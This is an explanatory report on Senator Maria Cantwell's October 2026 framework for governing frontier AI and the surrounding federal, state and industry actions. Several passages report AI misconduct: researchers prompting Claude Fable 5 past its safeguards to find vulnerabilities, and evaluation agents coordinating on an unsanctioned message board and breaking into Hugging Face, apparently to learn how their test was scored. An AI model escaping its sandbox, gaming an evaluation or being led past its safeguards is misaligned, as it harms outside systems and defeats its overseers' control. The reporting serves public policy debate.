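# Senator Maria Cantwell's Six-Part Framework for Governing Frontier AI (October 2026)

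## US oversight of frontier AI before October 2026

On October 7, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, published six principles for federal oversight of frontier AI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. In the summer of 2026, it included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such models answer questions, write software, and work as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Much of that year's argument over oversight began with the fact that a model able to find security flaws can be used either to repair or to exploit them. Lawmakers use "catastrophic risk" for the gravest possibilities, such as very large AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, or a loss of human control over AI systems.

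Cantwell's document contains no legislative text. During the summer before she published it, the federal government forced one company's models off the market and asked another company to hold a model back, without a statute written for the purpose. A week before publication, senators conceded that their talks on such a statute had stalled.

### The committee and the agencies

Cantwell is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee handles bills on interstate commerce, communications, technology policy and technical standards, and it oversees much of the Commerce Department, so a bill setting safety rules for AI developers would normally go through it. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on sending it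 to the full Senate. Cantwell can't schedule either, but she can question witnesses, offer amendments and bargain with the chairman. She also has some influence over her party's votes, which matters because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

Cruz and Cantwell have each served as both chair and ranking member of the committee. In July 2024, when she was chair and he was ranking member, Axios (2024) reported that he had filed dozens of amendments ahead of a markup, enough to take up hours of the committee's time. A year later, Cantwell was in the minority. Axios (2025) reported that she joined Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in opposing a moratorium on state AI laws that Cruz had put into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A ranking member with allies in the other party can evidently block a measure, but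 getting her own bill through the committee is much harder because the chairman can leave it off the agenda.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and methods of measurement. Most of its standards are voluntary, and companies follow them because customers or other agencies expect it. NIST houses CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced AI models, whose full name as of July 2026 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In 2024, Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored a bill to give the institute a basis in law, but that Congress never passed it.

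### What bound developers in autumn 2026

No federal statute set safety rules for frontier developers, but California, New York and Illinois had their own laws. California acted first, in September 2025, and New York followed that December with its RAISE Act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages the worst risks from its models. The laws make these frameworks public and require developers to report certain serious failures to the authorities.

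Policy groups disagree about how much this oversight achieves. AEI considers mandated transparency the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The two positions are partly compatible, since a disclosure law can catch a company that breaks its commitments but does little about commitments that were too weak from the start.

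California had started to go further with two more bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, though they did little to constrain anyone that autumn. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summarizes both. One tells a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a date of January 1, 2028. The other sets up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029.

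President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, directing agencies to build a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful new models, for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Fortune (2026). The order came out weeks late because officials had fought over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be before making it voluntary, at least on paper.

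### The White House steps in, June to August

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, a week after the order. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Press and policy writers often call models at this level "Mythos-class".

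On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls ordinarily restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. This directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. The directive was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

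The cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reran the exercise on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But this is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders have little from the government to compare it with, since Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

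Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access resumed the next day.

By then, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI launched the model on June 26 with around 20 partners, each of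 which needed government approval. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model generally on July 9.

ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The official's position fits the text of the order, since OpenAI was answering a request. But OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional, because it came less than two weeks after another part of the government had shut down a competitor's product, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

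Neither company liked the arrangement. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, and Anthropic objected to the procedure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided that it acted under a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, which in the company's view it had not done here. By the end of June, a leading developer had therefore publicly supported a legal power to stop releases, which went further than most bills then in Congress.

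The voluntary framework that the June order had called for took shape in August. LaCasse reported that the White House shared the framework's outlines with a handful of technology companies but published no specifics. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to ask for its release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

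### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answer keys.

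The petty motive for the break-in was part of what made the case alarming. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no outside criminal had taken control of them. The attack came out of a developer's own testing, so legislation that applies only once a company puts a model on sale would not have covered it.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans for a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee to investigate. He asked the company to answer 16 questions by October 1. He called the test "reckless," as well as OpenAI's reported failure to take mitigating steps after discovering the attack.

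### The Senate talks

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. The Semafor reporter Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the warning had jolted lawmakers. Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, were already drafting a bill. Gold's sources called it the only bill with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it within a week. OpenAI lobbied Congress to act and, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, supported the talks more than any other company.

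In March, Cantwell told a reporter that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). She had also given the negotiators feedback in the past, but by mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed her as outside the negotiations, even though the bill was headed for the committee on which she leads the Democrats. She opposed a light-touch approach, and she opposed letting federal law displace state law (preemption) if the federal standard was too weak. On the Senate floor on September 15, she asked for strong federal standards with independent testing.

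The negotiators released no text, so accounts of their differences are second-hand. Cruz described a narrow bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which on its face leaves out an episode like the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported debate over a broader "duty of care", under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and the commerce secretary could ask them for proof. Such a duty is looser than a written standard because it leaves open what counts as reasonable until someone challenges a company's choices. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that disagreements over how far to go had resurfaced within a day of Gold's first report. The market-news service Newsquawk, citing the Washington outlet Punchbowl, added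 that the senators had been close to a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Those disagreements reportedly concerned risk disclosure requirements for companies and a power for the Commerce Department to seek injunctions.

On September 16, ARI (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws. They wrote that the leading labs' recent voluntary commitments were a step forward but went only as far as the companies would allow. Meanwhile, the president was calling the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

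Members of Congress had many other proposals, but none had close to the votes needed to pass. A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a "kill switch" that the companies would control. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was preparing a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development.

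Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the November midterm elections and probably for the rest of the year (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). On September 29, two of the negotiators, Cruz and Klobuchar, told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

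## What Cantwell's framework proposes and why

Cantwell published her framework on October 7, eight days after Cruz and Klobuchar told reporters that their own talks were at a standstill. According to *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, the framework's six principles "must drive the legislative and executive actions" needed to deal with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. The administration could act on parts of the framework without a vote in Congress, since NIST already writes standards and CAISI already tests models, but it would almost certainly need Congress to make the standards binding.

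Congress did not yet have a bill to vote on. A Democratic committee aide, speaking anonymously in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), said that the framework could develop into more than one bill and that the goal was bipartisan legislation. Splitting the framework would make sense because its principles call for quite different laws. A rule on auditing a handful of AI developers has little in common with funding for worker training, and senators who want one may not want the other.

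The timing was also political. *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026), a Seattle Times story carried by the Daily Chronicle, described her as betting on a rapidly changing landscape, growing public anxiety and pressure from parts of the industry. Roll Call noted that the framework could set the tone for her return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate. They won it in November, with a majority of 56 to 44 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

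### The six principles

The titles below come from the release, and the explanations draw on the release and on Roll Call's report.

1. Clear, enforceable federal safety standards for frontier AI development and deployment. NIST would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would update them as the technology changes.
2. Continuous testing, reviewing and auditing to verify that developers meet the standards. Government and outside experts would keep testing covered models (those to which the rules apply), and developers could not release one until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards.
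3. Transparency and accountability through disclosure, oversight and consequences. Developers would publish the risks of their models and the steps they take against them, and would report safety incidents to the authorities.
4. Public-private partnerships to benefit the public good. Government and industry would work together on AI for cyber defense, and federal agencies would help state and local governments protect essential services.
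5. Protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential AI. This covers children's use of AI products, funding for worker training, and the use of AI in important decisions about people.
6. US-led global cooperation in adopting and upholding common AI safety and security standards. The United States would take a leading part in setting international rules.

Cantwell's summary was that managing the risks takes "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures", which covers only the first half of the list. Most of the argument over the framework has been about that half, because it would impose new duties on the companies that build frontier models. The second half would affect many more people, including schoolchildren and the staff of small-town water utilities, but Cantwell has said less about how it would work.

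According to the release, Cantwell has promoted many of the principles for years, and the record mostly supports this. When she chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, it approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, her 2024 bill with Young on the AI Safety Institute. The committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists three Democrats, three Republicans and an independent as the bill's leaders. The bill also promoted research partnerships between government, business, civil society and academia, an early form of the fourth principle. Cantwell later reintroduced it with Young, Blackburn and the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*.

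Her position on whether standards should be mandatory has changed more. Roll Call reported that a bill by Young that she co-sponsored earlier in 2026 would have had the NIST center develop voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted enforceable standards and an audit that a model must pass before release. The events of the summer seem to be the main reason for the change.

### Cantwell's case

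Cantwell's main example was the breach at Hugging Face. At a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, she described how a model had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a developer runs tests, and attacked another company. Turning to biological weapons, she warned that AI could help design new pathogens that are difficult to detect and counter. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she concluded that the federal government must lead the testing of frontier models, drawing on the national laboratories and on its experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security.

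Cantwell was arguing against self-certification, under which a developer checks its own model and declares it safe. She said its supporters think "we just have to go fast", and answered that the thing to do fast was to agree on "the right security layers to protect our citizens and our nation". Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and was testifying that day, agreed with her. He said Americans don't accept paperwork as the response to massive safety and national security concerns in any other field.

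That overstates things a little. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator mostly checks afterwards. But the government writes those standards, carmakers have to meet them, and the government can order a recall when a car falls short. Federal law has no equivalent for frontier AI. So the comparison with cars supports Cantwell's argument for a binding standard to test against more than her argument about who should do the testing.

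Her case for government testers is strongest on weapons. A tester can't judge whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear device without knowing which details matter, and the United States keeps much of that knowledge secret. So a company could test its model in good faith and still fail to recognize a dangerous answer. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because private firms employ many of the best experts. The committee aide seemed to accept this, suggesting to Roll Call that outside testers might have the right expertise on agents that deceive their operators.

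By September her warnings had become more urgent. On September 15 she warned of autonomous AI "swarms" and said that Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing for frontier models (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'*). At the summer hearing she had spoken of a single model attacking Hugging Face, but METR had since found that hundreds of agents took part, so "swarm" is a fair word. Swarms also make any testing regime harder to design, because a test on one copy of a model may reveal little about what hundreds of copies will do once they can pass messages to each other.

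Three years before September 2026 was the autumn of 2023, around the time the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute. The complaint about lost time is reasonable, with some qualification. If Congress had passed a bill for voluntary testing standards in 2024, developers still would not have had to submit to independent tests. But the government would have had more time to hire testers and work out methods, and would now be better prepared to run a compulsory system.

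In an October 13 letter, Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote that companies and security researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes the letter. The figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because it covers incidents still under examination and combines sandbox escapes with "other unexpected actions", which could include many harmless ones. Individual cases are better evidence. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that in September companies disclosed new incidents of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests.

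She also makes an economic argument. A common claim is that safety rules would hand the lead in AI to China. Cantwell replied in the October release that the United States can lead if its systems are "safer and more secure" as well as more capable. In March she had told AI & Tech Brief that a federal standard should sustain innovation while giving consumers, businesses and communities "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use". The idea is that a hospital or a bank will adopt AI sooner if somebody other than the seller has checked it. This is plausible for such cautious buyers. It is much less certain that customers abroad would choose an audited American model over a cheaper, unaudited one, and the release offers no evidence that they would.

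Another part of the case for the framework is that states, technology companies and the White House were already acting, but without coordination, as Stiffler (2026) described in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. Lau and colleagues reported examples of all three from September: Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and a court order in one state is a clumsy way to govern a model that people use everywhere. A single federal standard would deal with both problems if it were strong enough, and Cantwell has set that condition for any talk of displacing state law.

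However, an audit before release, Cantwell's best-known remedy, would have come too late to prevent her best example, an attack that began in testing. She appears to have seen this problem. Her standards would apply to development as well as deployment, and her press release lists "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments" among the catastrophic risks. Developers would then have to run their tests safely. That requirement would be effective only if someone inspected the testing environment before a dangerous model went into it, which is more intrusive than checking a finished product.

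### Defensive AI and help for state and local governments

The fourth principle begins with "defensive AI", which means protecting systems with models that can find security flaws. Roll Call reported that Cantwell wants government and industry to work together on defensive AI to counter AI-powered cyberattacks. She also wants the federal government to help state and local governments protect "critical infrastructure and essential services".

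Many others shared the worry by the time she wrote. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June that models able to overwhelm those defenses were months away. At the summer hearing, Cantwell argued that people had not grasped how dangerous AI cyberattacks could be, even leaving aside biological and nuclear weapons. Ramzanali's first recommendation to her was to harden all existing critical infrastructure. He said the country should not accept a future in which attacks on banks, hospitals and telecommunications become a regular part of life.

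Local governments are an obvious place to start because they tend to be among the last to patch their software. Cities, school districts and water utilities often run old software with few security staff. After a flaw is found, someone must write a patch and everyone who runs the software must install it. Attackers can exploit any organization that hasn't yet done so. Faster discovery of flaws could even leave local governments worse off for a while, if attackers learn about the flaws sooner and patches arrive no faster.

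In August, two months before Cantwell's release, California's governor announced a similar initiative to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure providers use AI to detect and respond to cyberthreats. Law360's *Calif. Unveils Novel AI Cyber Defense Plan For Critical Assets* called it the first of its kind. California is rich and has most of the leading AI companies. A federal version would matter more to states with neither advantage, and attacks cross state lines, so there is a good argument for sharing the cost nationally.

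Cantwell's letter with Rounds, who chairs the Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, gives the best idea of what she wants the federal side of the partnership to do. The senators wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump had just put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the force was to assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The deadline was therefore around the end of January 2027, so the letter arrived early enough to influence the assessment.

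Cantwell and Rounds asked for a national response built around "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI". They wanted NIST to speed up its work on standards and risk management, and the administration to give CAISI the budget and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models. (The letter uses the center's newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) They also asked that CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories be able to independently test models for serious national security risks, with qualified outside testers supplementing the government's work.

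The letter mostly requests more government capacity, much of which the administration could provide without a new regulatory statute. That probably made it easier for a Republican to sign. Rounds's signature shows that Cantwell can find Republican support for better-funded federal testing and for cyber defense. It is weaker evidence that Republicans support her most demanding idea, requiring developers to wait for an independent audit before releasing a model.

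Defensive AI and the audit requirement can also conflict. Defenders want the most capable model as early as possible, and a rule that delays release delays it for them too. The June shutdown of Mythos 5 had a similar effect on the partners who were using it for security work. A bill could avoid the problem by letting vetted defenders use a model during its audit, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small city is less likely to qualify than a large bank.

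### Children, workers and consequential decisions

The fifth principle covers what the release calls "other AI harms", as distinct from catastrophic ones. According to Roll Call's brief account, the framework addresses children's use of AI products, funding for worker training, and the use of AI in "consequential decisions". These harms come mostly from products already on the market, often ones much less capable than a frontier model. For example, an employer can reject an applicant unfairly using quite simple software.

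American lawmakers had used the term "consequential decision" before. Colorado's 2024 AI law applied it to decisions with a significant effect on a person's access to jobs, housing, loans, health care, insurance and the like. Cantwell may well draw the line somewhere else when she drafts a bill. In the principle's title, she also calls for "human oversight" of AI with such consequences, which in practice means that a person can review and overturn what the software recommends. This gives less protection if reviewers have only two minutes per case and cannot see the reasons behind a recommendation, because they will then tend to approve it.

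Human oversight in this sense is different from human control of frontier models, which people worry about losing. A bank employee who reviews a loan refusal protects one applicant from a bad decision. Controlling an autonomous agent means being able to monitor it and stop it while it acts, even if it tries to avoid being stopped. Cantwell wants both, but a law that secured this kind of oversight would do almost nothing to secure control of agents, and the two would need different regulators with different skills.

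Cantwell's earlier statements hint at her position on workers but are vague. In March, she described to AI & Tech Brief a federal standard that would be "respectful of people's work". That could refer to jobs, or to the books, music and journalism that companies use to train their models, and the two call for very different policies. The framework mentions money for worker training, which suggests she means jobs. Worker training normally belongs to the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions, so Cantwell could not easily move this part of the framework through the Commerce Committee alone.

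Covering these subjects alongside catastrophic risk has advantages for Cantwell. Children's safety attracts votes in both parties. Blackburn and Blumenthal, for instance, had spent years on a joint bill about children online. Voters are also more likely to have seen their child use a chatbot than to have encountered a rogue agent. But each added subject brings its own opponents, and Cruz wanted a narrow bill. Separate bills, as the aide suggested, would let Cantwell pursue the audit rules without waiting for an agreement on chatbots and children.

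In November the National Governors Association called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That division would leave much of the fifth principle to the states. The two approaches are compatible if Congress sets a minimum and lets states go beyond it, but they conflict if a federal law on children or hiring replaces stronger state laws, an outcome Cantwell has opposed elsewhere.

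On the day the framework came out, a House Democrat proposed a third approach, draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits work well for harms to identifiable people, such as a child whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm. They work poorly for catastrophes, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer long before it had paid all the victims. This is a good reason to combine liability with the safety standards Cantwell wants.

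### International standards and the talks with China

Cantwell's sixth principle calls for common standards that countries both adopt and uphold, with the United States in the lead, because American rules alone would not be enough. She had already told the hearing that the country was regulating AI both for what might happen at home and for "what malign actors might do with this technology". A federal audit can keep an American company from releasing a dangerous model, but it can't stop a foreign developer from releasing an equally dangerous one, and an attack launched with that model could still reach American hospitals.

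On September 23, two weeks before the framework appeared, Cantwell and 16 other senators proposed a more specific version in a letter to President Trump, who was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping the next day. They asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the letter at length. A letter sent the day before a summit was unlikely to change the agenda much, so it is more useful as a guide to what the senators wanted from a longer negotiation.

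They wanted the two presidents to discuss standards for development and testing, the oversight and monitoring of models, and "enforcing human control over the use of autonomous systems". They also wanted the talks to cover "technological verification" of any agreement, so that each government could tell whether the other was complying. Much of this matches what Cantwell proposed for American developers in October. The letter suggests that she sees the international standards as largely the same as the domestic ones.

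Verification is the hardest item on the senators' list. Arms control inspectors can count missiles and visit known sites, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in secret, and a government that wants to hide a training run has many data centers to choose from. Researchers have suggested monitoring the specialized chips that training requires, since these are physical objects that few companies can make. But each side would have to let a rival look into facilities it considers vital to its security. Without some way to verify compliance, an agreement would rest on trust, and opponents of American rules could fairly ask why the United States should bind itself first.

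The senators argued that it was still worth starting with Beijing. The guardrails that the two countries develop, they wrote, "will serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide". The reasoning is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so rules that both governments enforced would cover nearly all of the most capable models. Some of Cantwell's earlier ideas about China had a different emphasis. GeekWire reported in 2025 that she was pushing for a "technology NATO", an alliance of friendly countries, as one way to counter China without relying on tariffs. She could pursue both, since allies with common standards would have more weight in talks with Beijing. But building an alliance to outcompete China would make it awkward to ask China to cooperate on safety.

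Other governments were already acting without American leadership. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, recorded that in September alone 20 governments and the European Union adopted a document titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and China produced the third version of its own AI Safety Governance Framework. The longer the United States goes without binding standards, the more likely common international rules will start from someone else's draft. American diplomats would also have trouble asking China to make its developers submit to outside testing while the United States leaves such testing to voluntary agreements. The sixth principle therefore depends heavily on the first, but the White House and many Senate Republicans wanted the domestic rules to stay voluntary.

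## The case for voluntary commitments: the White House and Senate Republicans

On September 29, 2026, eight days before Cantwell published her framework, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a short set of safety commitments. The document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explain that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to start using the term.

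### What the companies promised

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day, but Amazon did not sign.

The accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

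1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal checking team. This team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses independently whether the controls work.
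4. An independent committee of the company's board. It oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Large companies already manage their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board, so the signatories would be adapting a system they know how to run. The accord also covers training, which an audit just before release does not. The promise about hacking addresses a problem that has already occurred. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

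The accord itself provides no penalty if a company breaks its promises. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump did say that the government would "nab" those who misuse frontier models, and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which may be the agency best placed to hold a signatory to its word because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, sometimes by breaking public promises.

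Existing law still applies when a model causes damage. OpenAI already faced a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Trump could point to the export controls his administration had used against Anthropic in June. But a company that quietly skips its outside audit and has no accident risks little more than embarrassment.

### Speed, flexibility and China

One argument for voluntary commitments is speed. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, and two weeks later the companies had signed. The Senate negotiators had started earlier and still had not agreed on a bill. Even if a bill had passed that week, NIST would still have had to write standards before anyone had to meet them, whereas a company can begin improving its controls the day after it signs.

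Johnson also argued for flexibility. Duball reported that he said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a December 2024 report by a House task force on AI. If those ideas became outdated in under two years, a statute written in 2026 might too, and Congress finds it harder to repeal a statute than to ignore a report. Companies that meet regularly can revise a shared practice as soon as they learn it doesn't work. Cantwell's answer is to have NIST update the standards over time, which would help, but a federal agency will rarely move as fast as six companies that agree with each other.

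Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a fair reason to involve the developers, who know their systems best, but a weaker reason to leave the decisions to them. When a reporter asked why tech leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

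On China, Johnson argued that the United States "cannot have a moratorium" on AI development without losing its edge. Amodei, who had pressed harder than the other chief executives for a slower pace, also spoke of the need to win the race "and win safely". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, opens by predicting that the countries that harness AI successfully will shape the century's science, economy and geopolitics.

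Johnson's argument is strongest against a pause, which Cantwell did not propose. Its strength against an audit before release depends on how long the audit takes. The president's own June order allowed for up to 30 days of government access before a model's wider release. A compulsory check of similar length would delay American companies little more than the voluntary one, provided they were actually using the voluntary one, but a six-month check would be a serious handicap.

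The companies also made a commercial argument. Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. A developer whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers will presumably lose customers, so it has a reason to invest in controls even without a law. But this incentive is incomplete, because a bad enough failure would also do much of its damage to people who never bought the product.

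The voluntary approach still let government experts examine new models without a statute, as long as developers kept agreeing to it. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Commerce Department had already announced agreements in May that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help the center expand its work at a critical moment.

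The administration weakened its case by keeping the August evaluation framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary (quoted in Fortune, 2026). When a framework is secret, only the government and the companies can tell if a company ignores it, whereas customers, journalists and rivals could also notice if it were public.

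### A first step or a substitute for law

The accord states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Supporters interpret this in different ways. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as completing the job and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", a phrase Zuckerberg also used.

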